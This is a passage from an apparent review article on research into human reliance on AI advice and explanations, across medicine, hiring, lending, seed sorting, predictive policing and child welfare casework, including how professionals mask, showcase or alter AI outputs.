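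An explanation that only makes people follow the AI more will increase both the benefit from right predictions and the harm from wrong ones. To improve people's judgment of the AI, it has to increase the benefit without increasing the harm, or reduce the harm without losing much of the benefit. None of the three explanations did this for lay people. The differences in overall gain were small enough to be due to chance, but the greater harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant.

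The language model's written reasons rarely mentioned features that were not in the photograph. More often, they applied a real warning sign to a feature that was unclear or only partly present. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Lay people could see the uneven shape but could not know how often harmless moles have one. They also trusted written reasons that dermatologists had rated as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when these were vague or generic.

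In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The AI was correct about 79% of the time, while the physicians' first diagnosis without its help was correct in only 11.5% of cases. The AI's help raised the physicians' accuracy by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the prediction gained the most, 25.8 points, and those who saw written reasons gained the least, 17.7 points, but this difference could be due to chance.

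Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In an interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu attributes this to their expertise. Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

A simpler reason to expect small losses is that physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one kept the same score. To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports Xu's account, but one of the measures behind it partly reflects skill at diagnosis. The researchers counted people as deferential if they were right about some cases when the AI was right and about none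 when it was wrong, so someone who ignored a wrong prediction and then made a different mistake would also count as deferential.

Written reasons had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI. A physician who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, even if the explanation has not improved her diagnosis.

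The benefit of an explanation does not always shrink steadily as expertise grows. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes a study in which an AI's annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists' accuracy improved slightly but not significantly, though they became more confident. The other physicians may have known enough to use the annotations while still having something to learn from them.

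### Seeing the AI's answer first

The timing of the AI's prediction also mattered in the dermatology study. In each experiment, some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction from the start and reconsidered their answer after the researchers hid the prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but people who saw the AI's prediction first did worse when it was wrong. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share classified as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI came first. Forming an opinion first seems to have helped these physicians resist bad advice.

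Delaying an AI's suggestion can also make it less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and hardly helped afterwards. An early suggestion can bring to mind a disease that a doctor would not have considered, but it can also stop her from thinking of the right one. Which effect matters more probably depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the doctor would have missed the diagnosis alone.

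### Fast decisions and reasons to refuse

Professionals often have less time than the participants in these experiments. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied people who had to screen many proposals quickly. MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, had received proposals for improving access to healthcare worldwide. In a field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 of them should advance to the next round. The evaluators worked without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

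Evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than evaluators without it, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. This figure combines evaluators who saw the AI's reasons with those who saw only its recommendation. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier account of the experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the two groups separately. Reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI when it recommended accepting a proposal, or when it recommended rejection on objective grounds, meaning facts an evaluator could verify. When it recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons.

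The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. Lane and colleagues compared the results with experts' in-depth evaluations of the proposals. Both AI groups did better than people working alone, but the group given reasons did no better than the group without them. Reasons also appeared to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

A bank would have difficulty noticing if written reasons for an AI's predictions led a loan officer to refuse more good borrowers, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. The reasons also give the officer something to tell applicants, which may make a refusal feel more justified than it is.

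In a working paper, Lane and colleagues link the evaluators' reliance to the mental effort of rapid screening. Evaluators can accept a coherent argument instead of reading a proposal and forming their own view. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment faced the same kind of task, so the results cannot show that people with more time would have resisted the argument.

In the mouse-tracking data, when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its output were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI gave reasons. Reading closely may have helped them find mistakes, or they may already have doubted the recommendation and been looking for a reason to overrule it.

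### One line of reasoning or a list of possibilities

Spitzer and colleagues provide the best evidence that a detailed explanation can help professionals. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format. The first format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third set out step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

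| Format | Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

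The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's mistakes, but their results support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, while those shown the list followed 63% or more. Radiologists shown a diagnosis with little or no explanation resisted wrong diagnoses just as well as those shown step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group outperformed them because it received better advice and followed the AI more often when it was right.

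More accurate advice could explain much of the advantage of step-by-step explanations. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it did not. One more correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by as much as 5 points, and the gap between the two groups was 7.2 points. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's output was correct, but not significantly so in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That second comparison leaves out the cases where AI advice made the most difference, and each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so neither result firmly establishes how much of the gap came from more accurate advice.

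Even on a cautious reading, detailed reasoning made the radiologists somewhat more willing to accept correct advice but not noticeably more willing to accept wrong advice. In the earlier formula, g rose and l stayed about the same. The lay people who judged moles responded differently.

The list had a different effect from the reasoning, although their average lengths were similar, at 209 and 189 words. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists may choose among them instead of thinking of a sixth. A single line of reasoning leaves other diagnoses open, and a mistake in one step may prompt a radiologist to look for them. The researchers think lists could work better with more accurate models. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful.

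Specialists can also benefit from explanations in terms they already use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted an AI more when it marked regions of the image and described them in words. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports an increase in accuracy as well.

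### Facts that the AI does not have

The loan officer's best reason to overrule the system is information it lacks, such as the roadworks. An explanation might help her use that information by showing what the system has left out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing an AI's reasoning helps people use such information.

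In one study, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. Each job candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. Personality fit mattered most. One extra point multiplied the odds that the correct answer was "hire" by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. Participants could study ten past decisions to work out the pattern.

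For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same facts that the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants judged each candidate once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer but received no feedback on their answers.

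One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other groups watched its reasoning appear word by word, either as one line of argument or as three that reached the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only the participant knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
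| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups rightly relied less on the AI once they had a fact that it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning did not reduce their reliance enough and benefited less from the fact. A single line of argument had almost the same effect on agreement as three. Asking people to decide alone first did not prevent the problem, even though it seems to have helped the physicians in the dermatology study.

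The loss was modest, at 2 to 3 points out of 18. Some of it may also reflect a higher starting point, which leaves less room to gain. The gain is the change in accuracy from the first 20 candidates to the second 20, and displayed reasoning slightly improved decisions about the first 20, when the AI was more accurate than the participants. The participants were not professional recruiters, and Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts might trust their own knowledge more or be more impressed by reasoning in the jargon of their field.

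The loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu seems to conflict with the hiring result, since the algorithm's reasons helped well-informed evaluators. The kind of mistake may explain the difference. The loan evaluators did best when they reacted to contradictions in the reasons, which a careful reader can see. In the hiring task, the AI could reason well about education and experience and still reach the wrong answer, so nothing in the text would look wrong. Participants had to remember what was missing and judge whether it outweighed what they had just read.

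People also find it hard to recognise when an explanation would help them use what they know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants how much they would pay for an explanation of why an AI had rated a borrower as high-risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and the explanation would reveal whether the gap was the reason for the rating. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

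This information made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had good reason to discount the rating if the gap had caused it, but not if something else had. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, apparently because they felt they now knew enough. It rose by 23.7% when the researchers guided them through the logic.

The baker's case has the same structure. Suppose there is an even chance that the dip in sales caused his high-risk score, and that the officer should lend if it did and refuse if it did not. If she knows about the roadworks but not the reason for the score, she will be right half the time whichever she chooses. If she knows the reason but not about the roadworks, she has no grounds for treating the dip as temporary. If she knows both, she can make the right decision every time. Knowing about the roadworks therefore makes the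 explanation more useful to her, and she would be mistaken to skip it.

### Leaving the explanation unopened

Chan's main experiment shows a less innocent reason for not looking at explanations. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and reviewed pairs of requests for real $10,000 loans from unemployed people. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could fund the loan the AI recommended or approve both. Before deciding, they chose whether to see the AI's prediction and an explanation of it.

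In an experiment with AI predictions about loans, about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the prediction, which could help them earn the bonus, but was also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem.

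The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them, so participants had reason to expect that it would make the profitable choice uncomfortable. When Chan replaced the demographic facts with arbitrary details, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared, so a general dislike of extra reading cannot account for that difference. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, people were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally.

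Chan describes the avoidance as consistent with willful ignorance. Participants who could penalise the loan officers for accepting biased recommendations imposed 51% higher penalties on officers who had chosen not to find out.

Many people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, so the wish to avoid an awkward discovery only partly explains why people skip it. But because some people do skip it for that reason, a bank cannot infer trust from its records of who opens explanations. An officer may accept a score without opening the explanation because she trusts the system, because she is busy, or because she has a target to meet and suspects that the reason for the score would be hard to defend.

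### Why explanations help some users and mislead others

Expertise alone does not explain the differences between these results. The physicians and radiologists resisted bad advice better than lay people did, but in Lane and colleagues' experiment, reasons had the same effect on the 72 evaluators with experience of MIT Solve as on the 156 without it. The type of question may have mattered more. Reasons swayed people on subjective questions, such as how original an idea is, where even an expert has no firm standard to test them against. Reasons made no difference on average on factual questions, where an expert can check them against evidence, as when a radiologist looks at a scan to see whether it shows fluid around the lung.

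An explanation therefore seems most useful when the reader can check its claims and has time to do so. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, while Lane and colleagues' evaluators were screening proposals in bulk. The format also affects what the reader can check. Step-by-step reasoning can show where an error occurs, whereas a reader given a list of five diagnoses may simply pick one.

When professionals have private information, checking whether an explanation's claims are true is not enough, because the explanation can still omit the most important fact. People in the hiring experiment knew which fact was missing and still gave it too little weight. Chan's participants valued explanations properly only after being shown how to combine them with private information.

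Differences in expertise, workload, format and private information fit the results, but a direct test could still rule some of them out. No experiment varied all four together, and the studies used different tasks and AI systems. Chen, Gao and Liang found that a brief explanation persuades about as well as a long one, so shortening explanations is unlikely to be enough to reduce their influence.

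Feature contributions may be more useful to the loan officer than a fluent paragraph, provided she asks whether she knows something about each one that the system does not. If last year's fall in sales contributed most to the baker's score, her knowledge of the roadworks may be a reason to depart from it. If his debts contributed most, the roadworks give her no reason to do so.

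## How professionals explain AI decisions to clients

If the loan officer refuses the baker, he will ask her why. So far she has been free to overrule the score. Some organisations have taken that freedom away from their staff but kept the conversation: a system makes the decision, and a professional has to present it to the person it affects. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied professionals in this position at a bank, a seed company and a recruitment department. (Anne-Sophie Mayer, the first author, is not the Mayer who co-wrote the 1995 definition of trust.)

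The three researchers had been doing separate fieldwork on AI in the workplace. When they discussed their cases, they noticed that every case involved experts who had to explain decisions they could not easily overrule, so they decided to compare the cases.

| | Bank | Seed company | Recruitment department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | German bank, about 135,000 employees | Plant breeder, about 3,000 employees | Consumer goods firm, over 200,000 employees |
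| Fieldwork | January 2019 to January 2025 | March 2021 to April 2023 | October 2018 to April 2022 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
| Interviews with experts | 55 loan consultants | 15 seed sorters | 35 recruiters |
| Interviews with clients | 15 customers | 8 supply chain managers | 21 senior managers |

The recruitment figures add up to 56 interviews, but the paper's text gives 46. "Client" here means anyone who depends on the expert's decision, including colleagues.

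Mayer and colleagues were interested in authority, which they define as the right to issue decisions that others are expected to accept. A job title does not guarantee it. In an earlier US Army study they cite, commanders often resisted advice from mental health specialists because they saw them as outsiders who knew nothing about their missions. Authority also differs from trust, since a client may accept a decision without believing the reasons for it.

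### Loan consultants who hid the tool's reasons

Until 2017, the German bank's loan consultants had a good deal of discretion. They followed some fixed rules, such as not lending to the unemployed, but in a borderline case they could approve a loan at a higher interest rate. When they refused a loan, they gave a reason the customer could recognise, such as existing debts, and said the refusal protected the customer from borrowing too much. Customers generally accepted this.

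The bank then gave the decision to a machine learning tool. The consultant entered the customer's data, clicked "make a decision", and saw either an approval with its conditions or a rejection. Each rejection came with a page of bullet points that approximated the reasons for it. Management expected the tool to make decisions more consistent and reduce defaults.

The consultants often could not understand the page. One wanted to know how a customer with an above-average income and no debts could be refused, and what "unstable financial situation" meant. They also feared for their jobs, with one speaking of "rationalizing myself out of the equation", because a customer who saw how little they now did might apply online instead.

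The bank's consultants kept the screen turned away from customers and gave reasons of their own. If the page showed that a customer's income was too low and the consultant disagreed, she might tell him that inflation had raised the bank's income threshold, or that his credit history was the problem. "How should the customer know?" one consultant said. Mayer and colleagues use the term "masking" for hiding the AI's output from a client and giving reasons from one's own expertise instead.

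Masking had a practical weakness because the consultants gave common reasons for refusal, which often didn't fit what the customer knew about his own finances. In one meeting, a consultant blamed a customer's credit history, and the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. When the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, the customer said, "Mhm, okay, weird."

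Few customers went further than that, because they assumed that the consultant knew more than they did. "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best," said one. Another thought he would try a competitor. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so the consultant rarely saw them again. If 40 of every 100 refused customers found the reason implausible, and one in ten of those said so, the consultant would hear four objections and see 96 people apparently accept her explanation, so she would have little reason to change it.

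The consultants were still largely masking when Mayer made a final visit in 2025. By then a manager worried that customers would see no point in a bank with branches and personal advisers if the technology did everything. But the paper does not show how many customers left, and people refused a loan have good reason to try another bank no matter how well the first one explains the refusal.

### Seed sorters who learned to read the images

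The seed sorters used to judge a batch by putting their hands into the bag, rubbing the seeds and looking at them closely. They then chose among 150 sorting parameters, such as colour and shape. Supply chain managers, who decided which buyer received which seed, relied on the sorters' knowledge but sometimes asked questions. One emailed to ask whether the defects in a batch of tomato seed mattered, because removing so much seed might leave too little for an Eastern European order.

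In 2017, the company's board decided to invest in machines that photograph each seed using X-rays, visible light and chlorophyll fluorescence, and immediately sort it with a machine learning model. The sorters now loaded the machines and cleaned the floor. They could not reverse a machine's decisions because it had already separated the seeds. The machine also produced a report with a graph and the features that had mattered most in the batch, and management expected the sorters to explain the results to the supply chain managers.

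At first the sorters masked, as the loan consultants had. If the machine rated a batch as poor, a sorter would look for a visible defect in the seeds and give it as the reason, without knowing whether it had affected the model's rating. One said, "You can't just tell them the model made it this way." Another admitted to feeling "a bit stupid" when a manager asked for a reason.

But the managers came back, because they needed to know what was wrong with a batch to choose a country for it, and they could not tell from "colour". One sorter guessed at discoloration, and later that week the manager complained about such answers in a team meeting.

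Meanwhile, the sorters, who watched the machine's images every day, began to notice recurring differences in colour, texture and internal structure. They wondered whether these meant that some seeds would come up late or unevenly. They compared notes and ran small research projects on how image features related to growth in the field. When a manager asked about a batch, they could now show an image and say what a pattern might mean for a particular climate. These conversations turned into weekly meetings, at which the sorters also asked where each batch was going and what mattered to the buyer.

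The sorters gained authority. Managers consulted them about doubtful batches and used their images in negotiations with buyers. The sorters also trained supply chain staff to read the images and to tell a real defect from a model's uncertainty. One sorter told managers, "you need to trust the advice because it's also our advice".

Some of this confidence had a factual basis. One sorter said he sometimes disagreed with the machine, but then heard from buyers that the seed was good and concluded that the model was better at the job than he was. Loan consultants never get this kind of evidence about customers they refuse. Buyers also cannot report on good seed that the machine threw away, but the company could check for it cheaply by planting some of the rejected seed.

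Mayer and colleagues do not report how well the sorters' readings of the images predicted growth, which matters because managers also used those readings to dispute customers' complaints. When a buyer complained about a batch, a manager would call a sorter for proof that the seed was good, and sometimes the company then blamed the buyer for poor handling and refused a refund.

### Recruiters who put the scores on display

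The recruiters had less authority to lose. They used to select candidates from résumés, test scores and motivation letters, then brief senior managers for ten minutes before each interview. The managers believed their own business experience made them better judges of who would succeed, and they complained when a candidate did badly. This was serious for the recruiters because their performance reviews depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

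In mid-2018, the firm introduced a tool that predicted candidates' suitability from their personality traits, based on patterns in employees' traits and performance. Recruiters clicked a button to reject everyone below a threshold and no longer saw résumés or letters. The tool supplied personality scores, graphs and a word cloud of the candidate's main traits. One recruiter had "no clue" why the tool had picked the traits it showed.

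The recruiters nevertheless centred their briefings on these outputs, which Mayer and colleagues call showcasing. A recruiter might tell managers that a candidate had a very good AI score and point to "assertive" and "modest" in the word cloud. Recruiters deliberately left out their own judgment, which managers had never valued, and hoped that figures would be harder to dismiss. At first the managers were impressed. One said that people who had passed such thorough selection "must have something".

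By 2019, the managers were asking what the figures meant. "So, a personality score of 59, is this good or bad?" one asked. When told it was low, he asked why. The recruiters could not make the scores useful without a standard of comparison. Late that year, they began four months of work with the developers on a new report that the tool would generate automatically for each candidate. It described each score in words and plotted the candidate's traits against those of high- and low-performing employees. It also marked unusually strong and weak traits and suggested interview questions about them. The researchers use the term "calibrating" for adjusting the output in this way so that it seems self-explanatory.

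Managers started asking candidates about their low scores. One manager was undecided about a candidate because she seemed intelligent but he doubted her motivation. He cited her AI score, the highest of all the candidates, as a reason to hire her. The recruiters felt that managers were finally taking their advice.

The recruiters had written the report's descriptions and chosen which employees to use for comparison, but the report looked neutral. Managers who thought they were seeing only data could not question these choices as the recruiters' judgments. Mayer and colleagues suspect that this will eventually weaken the recruiters' position because nobody can see what they contribute, but the fieldwork ended too early to find out.

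### Four practices and two conditions

Applied to the baker's loan, the four practices would look something like this.

| Practice | What the expert does | What the loan officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the AI's output and gives reasons from her own expertise | Turn the screen away and say that the bank wants a longer record of profits |
| Showcasing | Presents the output and adds little or no judgment | Show the baker his score and read out the graph |
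| Enhancing | Combines the output with new knowledge of what it means | Show him that last year's sales raised his score, and tell him what she has learned from similar cases |
| Calibrating | Has the output adjusted so that it seems to explain itself | Ask the developers for a printout that compares him with bakers who repaid |

Mayer and colleagues attribute experts' choice to hide or display an AI tool partly to whether clients regard their expertise as unique. Clients at the bank and the seed company did, so the experts there saw the tool as a threat to what made them valuable and hid its output. Clients thought little of the recruiters' expertise, so the recruiters saw the tool as an opportunity and displayed it.

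The other factor is whether experts meet the same clients often enough to learn what those clients need. Both the masked and the displayed explanations were too general. The seed sorters and recruiters found this out because their clients kept asking questions, but the loan consultants never found out.

| | Clients regard the expertise as unique | Clients doubt that it is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | Seed sorters: masking, then enhancing | Recruiters: showcasing, then calibrating |
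| Mostly single meetings | Loan consultants: masking throughout | No case |

If the account is right, we should expect experts in the empty cell to showcase the AI's output and to keep doing so even when clients understand little of it. One example might be a call-centre worker who reads out an insurance system's decision to strangers.

### Trust in the tool and trust in the professional

The experts in all three organisations had to rely on the tool, so their reliance does not show whether they trusted it. The way they presented the tool does not show this either, because the recruiters praised scores they could not interpret and the seed sorters hid results that they had some evidence were good.

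Consultants at the bank trusted the tool less when they could not explain a decision even to themselves. Customers doubted the consultant instead. A customer who is told about a bad credit entry that he doesn't believe exists may conclude that the consultant is mistaken or the bank is careless, but he cannot conclude that the tool is wrong, because he has not seen what it produced. Masking the tool's output may also let errors survive. A customer who reads on the page of reasons that his income is too low can point out that the consultant left off a zero, but he cannot catch that mistake if he is told about new thresholds instead.

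The seed sorters could not at first explain the tool's predictions to their clients. This embarrassed them, and their clients kept asking, so they studied the tool until they could say something useful. Their trust in the tool and the managers' trust in them then grew together. In recruitment, clients' questions led to a better display of the scores, but there is no sign that the recruiters came to understand the predictions better. The managers' trust in the tool grew, and the recruiters' influence came to depend on it.

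The explanations did not make the tools more accurate. The bank would have refused the same customers without them, and the machine would have rejected the same seeds. Better explanations could improve only what clients did next, such as choosing a suitable country for a batch of seed. The recruiters' explanations also affected the final hiring decision, because senior managers still made it. Whether hiring improved depends on how well the scores predicted performance, which a higher interview pass rate would not measure.

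### Police officers who replaced the predictions

The experts in these three cases could change their explanations but not the decisions. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, describes a case in which the people who had to explain an AI's predictions could also change them. The researchers observed a group of intelligence officers in the Dutch police for 565 hours over 31 months.

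The police had developed a system that predicted a week ahead where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. It divided the country into small squares and coloured the risky ones on a map. Local police managers, who decided where to send patrols, never really looked at the map. They left it to intelligence officers, who until then had mostly searched databases for colleagues and had little status.

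The officers began by copying every prediction into a document, which meant selecting a time slot on the screen 168 times a week. Managers found the lists too long and too vague to use. The officers then tried to find out why the system marked a particular square. One explained that the reason affected what the police should do, because a patrol might help if many crimes had happened there before, but if the prediction came from the residents' wealth, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks.

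The data scientists, who worked in another building, gave them a list of the variables but could not easily show which ones lay behind a given prediction. Waardenburg and colleagues treat this as a barrier that nobody could have crossed. It may have been more a matter of organisation than of mathematics. The system used logistic regression, which in its standard form adds up a weighted contribution from each of the 47 variables:

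log(odds of a crime) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇.

For any square, the developers could in principle have listed the largest terms in this sum. One officer asked for roughly that, and said even the top three would be better than nothing.

Without such a list, the officers looked for reasons in the police's own records and found at least one likely flaw. When a burglary happened sometime between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., while the residents were out, the system appeared to count it as an 8 a.m. burglary, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method.

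The officers had more success with the managers. They asked police on the street about each area, cut the average list from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects. They also made some questionable edits, deleting burglary predictions for places with no burglary in the previous week even though the model already took recent burglaries into account. This counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

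The managers were pleased, and when burglaries fell by 47% in a year, they gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. The managers invited the officers to present their advice at the start of management meetings.

By then the officers trusted the system less than they trusted the police databases. They had someone build a simple spreadsheet tool that summarised past crimes in a way they could follow, made their own recommendations from it, and used the system at most as a check. They did not tell the managers this, since the managers had asked for as little detail as possible and looked at their phones during explanations. The managers received a single slide of advice without a source, and they usually followed it. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman also report in *Hotspots and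 Blind Spots* that officers meant to support police action came to steer it.

The managers had therefore come to trust predictive policing more while the predictions were disappearing from the advice they received. Nobody measured whether the officers' own recommendations were better or worse than the system's.

The AI still made the loan decisions, and the consultants hid only its reasons. The police officers hid that they were now making the decisions themselves, so a manager who tried to judge the system by its results would have been judging the officers instead.

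### Caseworkers who changed the inputs

Professionals who can't overrule a tool or justify its result can instead give it different information. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, saw this during two years at a Wisconsin foster care agency, where they observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members.

The state required the agency to use an algorithm based on a questionnaire called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths. A caseworker answers 104 questions about the child, using information from the foster parents. The algorithm then recommends mental health services, determines what level of foster home the child needs, and calculates how much the state pays the foster parents. The questionnaire's developers had intended it to help people talk about a child's needs, not to produce these results.

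The payment was hard to defend to the foster parents who received it. The agency repeated the assessment every six months, and if a child was doing better, the payment fell. A foster parent who had taken a child to therapy and activities and helped him settle could therefore earn less. Some foster parents expected the same rate they had received for a previous child. A supervisor said they would demand $1,500 because they had received that much for the last child, and that caseworkers came under pressure to score children higher.

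Caseworkers often gave way to foster parents, and experienced staff taught new ones how to raise a child's score without attracting attention. Some foster parents were exploiting the system, but caseworkers also had good reasons to raise scores. Suitable homes were scarce, the basic rate was low, and another move could badly harm a child. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to care for him. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised his scores in advance.

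The raised scores made the results more acceptable but the data less reliable. Children were sent to services they did not need, and their records no longer showed how they were doing. Staff grew more distrustful of the algorithm, and 80% of those interviewed said the algorithm had damaged social work practice. This could become a cycle, since an algorithm deserves less trust when it runs on inflated answers.

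The staff also disagreed about what a good explanation would contain, so a single standard explanation would not have met everyone's needs, even within one agency. Caseworkers wanted to know about the trauma behind a child's behaviour. A therapist was more concerned with why behaviour was getting worse. Children often behave worse at first when therapy begins to work, and the algorithm would register only a decline.

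The same staff thought well of a second tool that the agency had developed itself. It tracks how a case changes rather than making a single prediction. In regular meetings, a team discusses a child under seven headings, such as relationships and the ability to cope with trauma triggers, and one trained member records the scores. The team works out its reasons while scoring and stores its notes with the scores, so nobody has to guess later what a number meant. Saxena and Guha report that the tool led to better outcomes for some families, but their evidence is what staff told them, and the agency had also invested heavily in training and supervision.

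### How far contact with clients explains the difference

Letting the bank's loan consultants meet customers more often might improve their explanations, but the evidence for this is weaker than Mayer and colleagues' account makes it seem. The seed sorters differed from the consultants in much more than how often they saw their clients.

The seed company's staff were explaining results to colleagues who had a practical use for the details, and they rarely had to give people bad news about themselves. They also had images to study, while the consultants had only a page of bullet points, and they heard from buyers whether the seed had been good. Any of these differences could have led them to learn more about the tool, even if they had met each manager only once. The amount of observation also varied, from about 31 days at the bank to about 180 in recruitment, and a different researcher studied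 each organisation, so some changes at the bank may have gone unnoticed.

The researchers also derived the two conditions from the same three cases the conditions are meant to explain. With only three cases and so many differences between them, other pairs of conditions would probably fit as well. The studies show much more convincingly that these practices exist and in what order they developed. A survey would probably have missed them, since the consultants hid the tool's reasons from customers and the police officers hid their methods from managers.

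In the police study, intelligence officers met their managers regularly and learned that the managers wanted short advice without reasons. In the child welfare study, caseworkers knew the foster parents well and learned that the parents wanted more money. Repeated contact seems to teach professionals what will satisfy a client, which leads them to explain a prediction better only when the client needs an explanation. The supply chain managers needed one because without it they would send seed to the wrong country.

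Language models may change the position of clients without such leverage. Mayer and colleagues studied only predictive AI, but they expect that newer systems could help experts tailor explanations to individual clients, or let clients interpret an AI's output without the expert. If a bank gave a refused customer its page of reasons, he could ask a language model about it at home and would depend less on what the consultant chose to tell him.

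A bank could test whether contact with refused customers improves consultants' explanations. It could randomly assign half of its consultants to call these customers a month later and ask what they had understood and what they had done about it. If contact matters, those consultants' explanations should become more specific than their colleagues'. The bank would also have to record the tool's stated reasons alongside the consultants', because otherwise it would count a consultant who had learned to invent more convincing reasons as a success.

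## How being judged by others changes the use of AI

The loan officer may have to explain her decision to people other than the baker. Her manager can look up how often she departs from the system's recommendations, and if a borrower defaults, an auditor may ask why she approved the loan. This scrutiny can change how much she relies on the system even if her opinion of its accuracy stays the same. Her manager may wonder what her own judgment adds if she follows every recommendation, which gives her a reason to follow fewer of them. But she also has a reason to follow recommendations she doesn't trust, because if she overrules the system and the borrower defaults, she has nobody else to blame.

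### Judged on the outcome or on the procedure

Which pressure is stronger should depend on whether others judge the officer by how her decisions turn out (outcome accountability) or by how she made them (procedural accountability).

The incentives suggest what each kind of accountability would do to her reliance on the system.

| What her manager rewards | Predicted effect on her reliance |
|---|---|
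| Accurate decisions, when every outcome becomes known | Follows the system when she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is |
| Few defaults, when nobody learns how refused applicants would have done | Readily follows recommendations to refuse, but hesitates over recommendations to lend |
| Signs of independent judgment | Follows the system too little |
| Compliance with the system | Follows it too much, even without trusting it |
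| Careful checking, with written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | Follows it more selectively, if she has evidence to check |

Procedural accountability can therefore increase or reduce reliance on AI, depending on what the manager regards as good procedure. In lending, outcome accountability favours refusals, because wrongful refusals leave no record of the mistake. Researchers have tested some of these predictions.

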